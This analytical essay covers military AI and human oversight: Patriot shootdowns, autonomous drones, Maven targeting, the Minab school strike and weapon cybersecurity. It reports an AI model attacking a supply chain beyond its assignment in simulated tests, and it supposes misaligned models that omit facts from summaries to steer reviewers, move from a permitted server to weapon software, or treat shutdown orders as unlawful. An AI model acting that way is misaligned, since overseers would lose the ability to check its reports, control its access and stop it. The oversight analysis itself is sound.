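The failure rate was tiny relative to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties around some 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have tracked every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be fewer than one per million. Most batteries were too far away to track most flights, but the Defense Science Board also puts the number of chances in the millions. It notes that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000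 to one. At that ratio, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots fired. If one flight in 4,500 had led to a mistaken shot, the Patriots would have fired at about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

People made similar mistakes without the software. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Automation may therefore make fewer errors than people do. The harder problem in 2003 was that the Patriot crews had trained to trust the software and knew little about when it was likely to be wrong.

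### Why the warnings did not help

Much of what went wrong was foreseeable. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly would be flying. Hawley writes that the Army originally advised against using that mode, but confidence grew after the 1991 Gulf War. He warned against that confidence in an unpublished 1992 paper. Later tests revealed classification errors, but crews' training did not account for them.

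Hawley traces the crews' errors to earlier choices about design, training and staffing. Ding (2024) compares the Patriot shootdowns with three other cases involving US military software. He does not deny that people made errors, but he puts more weight on how procurement officials and contractors developed the software. The difference matters for new weapons because an armed force can improve training after a weapon enters service but may not be able to redesign the weapon. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon is in service, and it wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

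The evidence from 2003 supports much of ARI's case. No operator in Kuwait could have rewritten the missile criteria in the minute available. But the Tornado might have survived if the radio link had worked and the IFF codes had not been missing, and those were problems in the field. The standby order before the second shootdown shows that commanders can add a safeguard to a weapon already in use, and that the safeguard can fail when the people relying on it misunderstand how it interacts with the software.

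After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistaken shot less likely, but a battery might not get permission in time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better systems for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones (IFF), and better links between air-defence systems.

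The Army later revised the software and tested a larger coordination centre to replace the two people in a van who had controlled each battery's fire. It also taught crews to question the system's classifications. But mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent" in the test of the new software, according to Hawley. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

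The Patriot case bears on whether people would stop a harmful system. Trained operators had the authority to hold fire, and in one case perhaps a minute to use it, but they did not stop two wrong shots. The case is not evidence about misalignment, because Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and had no aim of its own that could conflict with theirs. But operators would place the same trust in a misaligned system in the same position, and that system might also make its false labels more convincing than a radar glitch does.

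### What current weapons do on their own

Newer American weapons are often called autonomous because they steer themselves, even when people choose their targets. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for example, are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes first flew in 2025. Their software can hold formation and carry out manoeuvres, but the Air Force has said that a person will authorise any use of weapons.

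A one-way attack drone flies into its target and explodes. A photograph published by the Atlantic Council shows that the US version, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), had reached a US Central Command base by November 2025. The command has said that LUCAS can operate autonomously, but this could simply mean that the drone follows a set route to coordinates a person chose. In that case, it would be closer to a cheap cruise missile than to a weapon that selects its own targets.

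| System | What the software can do alone | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Find, classify and attack incoming threats | When to use that mode, and whether to stop a shot |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Fly and manoeuvre | Whether to use weapons, according to the Air Force |
| LUCAS | Fly to a target | What to attack, if they set the coordinates before launch |
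| Drone boats | Steer, patrol and keep station | The mission, and the use of any weapons aboard |
| Swarms | Divide up tasks and keep the drones apart | Depends on the design, and the Pentagon has published little |

The old air-defence weapons are therefore freer to attack without human approval than most of the new drones are known to be. That could change quickly, because many drones already carry cameras and enough computing power to recognise objects, and a software update might be enough to let them choose targets. Commanders have a reason to want that update, since an operator can't approve an attack by a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot.

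Several drone boat tests in 2025 went wrong before any weapons were involved. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, whose captain had to be rescued from the water. A person familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

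The Wall Street Journal reported in November on setbacks at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In a Navy exercise in May, more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software stopped responding to commands and sat idle, and sailors warned of a risk to life. The Journal also reported engine damage to the company's uncrewed jet and a 22-acre fire after a test of its anti-drone system. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

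The company has a point, because engineers run tests to find faults before a weapon is used. None of these reports describes a machine choosing to attack people, and idling is a sensible response to commands that software can't process. But the drone boats still exposed weaknesses that would matter in an armed fleet. Products from different companies failed where they connected, and one problem disabled many boats at once.

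### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants a single organisation to speed up adoption of such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". MeriTalk did not expect the command to exist for another year. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A four-star officer would lead it, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

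Congress will probably have a say. It passed a law that lets Special Operations Command develop and buy its own equipment, and the new command may need a similar law if "service-like" means that it controls its own purchases.

An office that already manages uncrewed systems will prepare the command through an effort called Project Agincourt. The plan is to have operators work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. According to Ding, Patriot's development suffered from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors. The plan could reduce that danger, because operators who help build a weapon may learn sooner what causes it to make mistakes.

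The same closeness could weaken independent testing if the people who want a weapon quickly also judge whether it is ready. A central buyer might also choose the same autonomy software for every kind of drone, which would make training and repairs easier but spread any fault more widely. Each service will set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). This could preserve some variety if the components can buy different software.

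### When a whole fleet shares one model

Thousands of weapons that run the same model can all make the same mistake. The British finding on the Tornado is a small example. The Patriot computer was programmed with overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, so any battery with the same settings could have made the same error with another aircraft that descended towards it without a working IFF.

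The faster a military launches autonomous weapons, the less chance people have to catch a mistake before it is repeated. Suppose a software update makes drones mistake a common type of ambulance for a missile launcher, and a commander has 200 drones with that update. If units launch 20 a day and someone reviews the strikes every evening, at most 20 drones fly before people can discover the fault. If the commander launches all 200 within an hour, they are all in the air before anyone has reviewed the results. Swarms are attractive in war because they can overwhelm an enemy in a single attack, but launching so many drones at once removes the chance to learn from the first few.

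Physical limits keep the damage from growing indefinitely. A one-way drone explodes only once. A Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds, which last roughly 20 seconds at its top rate of 4,500 a minute, and it can reach only about a mile. An uncrewed jet needs a runway, fuel and a ground crew to load its missiles. Even if every weapon in a fleet attacked the wrong people, survivors could refuse to refuel or rearm the weapons.

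These limits could loosen over time. Longer range brings more people within reach, and larger stockpiles allow more attacks. If the armed forces also automate refuelling and loading, ground crews can no longer end an attack by walking away. Commanders need a radio link to recall a drone, but the link may also make it easier for an intruder to hijack.

With today's limits, a runaway fleet of conventional weapons would most likely count as what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control, which is terrible but not permanent or worldwide. The largest danger might be retaliation. A foreign government hit by 200 American drones would not know that a faulty update had caused the attack, and it might retaliate before Washington could convince it.

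### Whether machines would refuse an order

Human soldiers can refuse orders, and this has limited what leaders can do with an army. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could remove this check. A leader who wants to seize power today has to persuade enough soldiers to help, or at least not to interfere. The leader would not need anyone's agreement if the weapons obeyed one person. The machines would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

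This argument is about misuse, but it also applies to misalignment. Soldiers may question a bizarre order no matter who sent it, but weapons that obey any properly authenticated order would obey a misaligned AI agent that had obtained the right credentials. Forethought adds that a would-be ruler might use AI systems that only appear loyal and later lose power to them.

Forethought's argument depends on robots and drones that can fully replace soldiers and are deployed throughout the armed forces. Such machines would be far more capable than any the United States has fielded. A few hundred one-way drones can destroy buildings, but they can't guard a parliament or arrest its members.

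Soldiers are also an unreliable check. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and most of those present did not try to stop it. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his aircraft between some of the villagers and the advancing troops. The Patriot crews show another limit, since they had no reason to refuse when their display showed an incoming missile. People can reject an order only if they can see that something is wrong with it, which is easier for a soldier told to surround a parliament than for an operator looking at a radar track.

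One reply is that engineers could build machines to refuse unlawful orders. A machine doesn't fear punishment or want revenge, and every copy could apply the same rule. If this worked, these machines might be a better safeguard against such orders than soldiers, some of whom will always obey them.

Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, but explains why such a rule would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, courts, legislators and the president may disagree about which orders are legal. A drone may also lack the facts to judge whether an order is legal, because the same order to block a road could protect a government or help to overthrow it. A leader could use other AI systems to draft justifications that the machines would accept. Operators of existing military AI make the legal judgments themselves, and commanders may be reluctant to leave those judgments to a weapon,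 especially in a war.

The more serious difficulty is that a weapon able to reject its commander's orders is also harder to control. It might refuse a lawful order by mistake, or an enemy might trick it into refusing during an attack. If it were misaligned, it could treat an order to shut down as unlawful. Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the weapon decide on its own only to hold fire, never to attack or to resist being switched off. Even that carries a risk in air defence, where a battery that wrongly holds fire leaves the people it protects exposed.

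Forethought also proposes limits that don't depend on a machine's judgment. It says that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that the armed forces should buy these systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would also reduce the chance that one faulty model disables or misdirects a whole fleet. Both measures would make a force slower to command and more expensive to test, and a command created to speed up autonomous warfare will be under pressure to reject them.

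## AI advice in targeting and command

People still approve most American strikes, but software increasingly determines which targets they consider. Even a program that can't fire a weapon can direct force, because it affects what people see, which options come first and how long they have to decide.

In 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly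 detected a vehicle but couldn't show who was inside. Without the detection, the helicopters would probably not have attacked.

When there are more targets than weapons, ranking affects which targets are hit. Suppose a headquarters has 3,000 possible targets and enough missiles for 1,000. If a software error moves a clinic from 2,500th place to 400th, a missile will probably hit the clinic, even though a person approves every launch. The approving officer sees a plausible entry near the top of the list and has little reason to question it.

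If software finds targets in minutes instead of days, reviewers receive more of them each day and can give each one less attention unless the headquarters adds reviewers. A misaligned system that controlled any part of this process would therefore have a way to harm people without controlling a weapon.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The main American software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, and all US combatant commands now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

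Maven first collects data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Analysts once gathered such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said this took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

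Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. That check has been necessary because Maven identified objects correctly only roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In the same data, Maven's accuracy was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since.

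Maven nominates targets by comparing new detections with existing records. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of sites, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating the entry. A nomination can therefore come from something a drone detected the same day or from an entry that nobody has checked for ten years.

The software also ranks the targets and proposes a weapon for each. CSIS says users can compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. According to Guardian reporting relayed by The Decoder, Maven also factors in stockpiles and how each weapon performed against similar targets, and it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal feature deserves the most caution because lawyers are among the few people in the process whose job includes objecting.

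Human approval involves several offices. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that intelligence staff build a list of possible targets and another of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. A three-star commander usually gives approval.

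A user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says Maven can then review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If Maven wrongly reports that a building is still in use, the building may go back on the list.

This efficiency makes Maven hard to give up. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison doesn't establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, because the larger cell, though slower per person, had a hundred times as many people who might notice a mistake. An armed force that keeps only the 20 also has no larger staff to fall back on if it has to stop using Maven.

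### What a language model adds

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon began replacing Claude in 2026 after a dispute over the terms of its use. A language model lets staff ask questions in ordinary English and get summaries of long intelligence reports. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said such models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

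Reports disagree about Claude's role in choosing targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined Maven and Claude system to generate and rank target lists. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on that made Maven easier to use and did not recommend targets directly. A source told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence. These accounts are partly compatible, because the Washington Post credited Maven as a whole, not Claude alone, with suggesting targets. A summary can still lead to an attack, as a recommendation can, if it leaves out a detail such as a new wall around a building.

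Other models may have played a part. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports an official statement that Grok had a role in strikes over 96 hours. But CSIS says that Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language-model features up to the time it wrote. The two accounts may refer to different months or different software.

In spring 2026, an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the material aboard as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. US forces planned an armed boarding, and aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. People checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation before the boarding,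 according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

An analyst who sees a yellow box on a photograph can check the photograph itself. But the chatbot's claim reached commanders in the same format as reports by human analysts, so the commanders had no obvious reason to trust it less. This account comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not commented on the case.

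Maven's users also can't read most of what its language models process. At one point in the Iran campaign, usage reached about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A token is a fragment of text, and four tokens make about three English words. If Maven had roughly 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, the average was 250,000 tokens each a day, or nearly 190,000 words, which would take more than 12 hours to read. Much of that text was probably source material that staff wanted the model to read for them, but if the model misread some of it, often nobody else had read it.

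### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting reprinted in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

The other famous figure, 13,000 strikes in 38 days, is a count of targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, used the word "targets", but Breaking Defense called them airstrikes in its summary. The White House also counted targets, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. Since several missiles may be fired at one target, the number of weapons fired was probably higher.

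It is harder to say how much of this pace came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry claim, more modestly, that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The tenfold figure may be a better measure of how much work each staff member could do than of how many targets the United States could hit.

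At a thousand targets a day, a single commander who approved each target separately and never slept would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers who each worked one 12-hour shift a day and did nothing else would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day. The table also includes a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

| Targets a day | One target every | Review time with 20 reviewers |
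|---|---|---|
| 342 (the 38-day average) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

The staff is hypothetical, and a real headquarters may have many more reviewers. The arithmetic also overstates the rush on the first day, because the United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades and could have reviewed them long before the war. The arithmetic fits targets found during the fighting much better. But earlier review helps only if the information is still correct at the time of the strike. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

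### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, but the government had not publicly accepted this finding by late September. Most of the details come from unnamed officials.

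The error began with an outdated record in the military's database, which still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as it had once been. Satellite images show that by 2017 the building was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old label.

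Officials disagree about why nobody caught the mistake. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CNN's sources said that the databases contained warnings about outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (Cohen repeats the claim in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Both accounts could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies, since a better warning system does little good if commanders ignore it.

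AI's role in the error remains uncertain. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Nobody has published evidence that Maven invented the target or misread an image of it.

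Maven may still have made the mistake harder to catch. Officials said it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice something odd. Hegseth had also cut most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and it did not review the school. A review might not have saved the children, because the team could have relied on the same database. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Central Command used an optional extra vetting step.

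Legal critics have blamed people rather than software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people.

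### Why people trust the machine, and when they should

If some staff did assume a target was sound because Maven had not flagged a problem, they made a mistake that psychologists have reproduced in the laboratory. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that usually flagged events correctly. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

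For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft, a task with military uses. Some participants received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

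This suggests that a short course on AI could make some officers trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than training anyone, so other differences between the groups might explain part of the result. Their participants were also members of the public. Professional targeting staff have more training and are accountable for their mistakes, though they also work under deadlines that no survey can reproduce.

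In the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, by contrast, the computer was right. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who believed it was an F-14 fighter, fired about seven minutes after take-off. The missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

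The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. The displays made mistakes more likely, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which is easy to get wrong in a battle. Software that displayed the word "climbing" might have saved the passengers. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their display, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who should have doubted theirs. Teaching people to distrust computers in general would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others, so they need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong.

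### Does AI advice cost or save civilian lives?

The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's investigation.

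Most of that rise came from the number of strikes, which increased by a factor of about 2.4, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. AI may have had little to do with either change, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, but they are evidence against the claim that it visibly made strikes safer.

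There is still a good case that AI advice could save lives. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack, but it gives no data on how well they work. A more convincing argument is that software could check far more images than people can. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. No headquarters has enough people to recheck thousands of old targets every week, but software could compare each one with a recent photograph and flag any new wall or playground.

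After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. The feature could prevent errors like Minab, where the warning signs had been visible from space for years. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The claim needs independent testing that also counts the errors the feature misses, because the number it catches means little alone. Staff may also become less careful once they know the software is checking, as the students in Skitka's study did.

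Stanley argues that people and machines should check each other for mistakes. The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. If a person and a program each miss 10% of bad targets, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But if both rely on the same outdated database, they may miss the same 10%, and the second check would then make people more confident without catching any more mistakes.

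### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That rules out a machine attacking without permission, but human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. Missiles hit the school in Minab after it had passed through a process designed to involve analysts, lawyers and commanders. In the case of the Chinese ship, people prevented a dangerous mistake because someone checked the evidence instead of relying on the report.

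Like a Patriot operator, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system and enough time to use it. When reviewers have less time per target, mistaken strikes can increase faster than the number of targets. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they have 14 minutes per target but only 50% when they have three. At 1,000 targets a day with 14 minutes each, ten nominations are wrong and one gets through. At 5,000 a day with three minutes each, 50 are wrong and 25 get through. The armed force would hit about five times as many targets but make 25 times as many mistaken strikes.

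Misalignment would be harder to catch than an outdated record. A model that both nominates a target and summarises the evidence for it could leave out whatever a reviewer might object to. Giving the reviewer more time would help little if they spent it reading the model's summary.

A misaligned system could act this way only through targets that seemed plausible, because staff would reject a target in Ohio however good the summary was. Plausible targets would include a great many people in a country already at war, and might include ships or bases of a country at peace with the United States. Wargame experiments with language models provide some evidence of how readily they recommend such escalation.

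War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that current human oversight can't keep up with targeting at machine speed, and that governments should redesign it and agree now which judgments must stay with people. One practical redesign would tie the speed of each decision to the quality of the evidence. A radar that has just switched on may need a decision within minutes, but a building known only from a ten-year-old record can usually wait until an analyst has looked at a recent photograph. Commanders would lose some surprise on the first day, when they most want to hit everything at once. They could recover some of the time spent on review by having software look for reasons to remove a target, as long as a different model put that target on the list.

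## Access to weapons through networks and software

The Pentagon gave Maven a role in American strikes, but an AI system that nobody chose for such work could also gain access to weapons. It might move across a connected network, write or alter the software that weapons run, or enter military systems through a company that supplies models or data.

Suppose an agent schedules truck repairs at an Army base and has permission to edit only maintenance records. If its server shares a network with computers that hold software for rocket launchers, and one of those computers has a weak password, a misaligned agent could break into that computer and gain access the base never gave it. Models that the military didn't deploy could also affect its equipment. For example, a contractor might use a commercial model to write code for a radar, and the soldiers who operate the radar might never know.

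### How easily people broke in

Most public evidence on the security of American weapons comes from tests by human hackers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests that military teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development. In nearly every major programme they tested, the teams found flaws that could wreck a mission. Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system.

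Most of the tools were simple. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, but a test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy can spend months trying to guess one.

The operators' failure to notice the intrusions is more relevant to AI. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no attempt to hide. In a third test, the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed.

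Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never had a cyber test, told GAO that their weapons were secure. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely defeated controls that were badly set up. Other officials objected that testers received more information and access than a real enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information and access help testers imitate a skilled attacker.

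The officials' objection is even weaker for an AI agent that the military itself has installed, because the agent starts with a valid account. One weapon in the review kept out remote intruders but not "near-siders", who can physically reach the equipment (a visitor touring a ship, for example), or "insiders", who have accounts. An agent on that weapon's network would count as an insider because it would have an account.

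Programmes did not always fix the flaws they knew about. One had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test, and testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place.

These results don't show how many weapons in service had the same flaws. Programmes can fix problems before a weapon enters service, and GAO kept the weapons' names secret. But the tests probably also missed many flaws, because most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and testers generally left out industrial controllers, which run equipment such as a ship's engines and fire suppression.

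### What has improved since

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more cyber tests during development, but that their contracts had improved less. Three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and contractors are responsible only for what their contracts contain. The Army published guidance on including these requirements in 2022. The Navy said in May 2026 that it expected to finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, about seven and a half years after GAO asked for it.

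More recent test results look somewhat better. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees weapon tests and judges whether systems are "survivable" (roughly, able to keep doing their job under attack). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six of 12 systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The other six fell short mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

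Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability includes withstanding missiles and jamming as well as hacking. Some networks and subsystems remained off limits to cyber testers. DOT&E had no cyber data on the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, and too little to judge whether Cyber Command's main collection of cyber tools would hold up under attack.

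Fewer people now oversee this work. DOT&E staff told GAO that job cuts had left them with more weapon programmes each, often outside their expertise, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls but did not identify any case where this had happened.

### What AI can do on a test range

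The military's test teams had skills that few people have. If an AI system has those skills, anyone who runs it can run as many copies of it as their computers can support.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network to test how well AI models can carry out a cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In the institute's spring 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished.

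In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserves that level for a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The classification is OpenAI's judgment of its own product, and the company restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

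These results don't establish that any model could take over a classified or isolated weapon. Nobody was defending the British test network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Office networks run familiar commercial software, which is described in models' training data, while much weapon software is secret. A frontier model needs racks of servers, so it can't copy itself into a missile's guidance computer. It would have to send commands from outside, which isolation is meant to prevent, or get a small program inside that could control the weapon without further commands.

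An intruder with full control of a weapon's computer may still be unable to fire it, because a crew may have to load the weapon or turn a physical switch. But the intruder could cause deaths by misleading the crew into firing at the wrong target, for example by deleting the codes that identify friendly aircraft or changing what operators see.

Some weapons are also less isolated than their managers believe. Several officials told GAO that their systems were safer because they typically had no direct internet connection. But a weapon may depend on an electrical system that is connected to the internet, and its radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside. In fiscal year 2023, "relatively simple" cyberattacks that used radio signals critically disrupted missions, according to DOT&E.

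In 2008, a malicious program spread to classified American military networks that had no direct link to the internet, because a person carried it in on a flash drive. Later, as deputy defence secretary, William Lynn called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

Isolating a network also doesn't protect against a model that the military installs inside it, as the Pentagon plans to do on its secret networks. The model would still need to find a way from its own server to a weapon, but it would already be past the barrier that stops outsiders. The permissions it receives therefore matter more than its score on a test range.

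### Software and its updates

The security of a weapon that accepts software updates depends on everyone who can change those updates. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Around 18,000 organisations installed the tampered updates. The hackers then broke further into the networks of about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The updates had valid digital signatures, which prove that software came from its supplier but not that it is safe.

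AI systems have begun to carry out attacks of this kind in simulations. In September 2026, The Next Web reported British tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had been asked to do this. Because the tests were simulated, the figures don't show how often the attack would work against a real supplier, but they suggest that a model could attempt one without a hacker's instructions.

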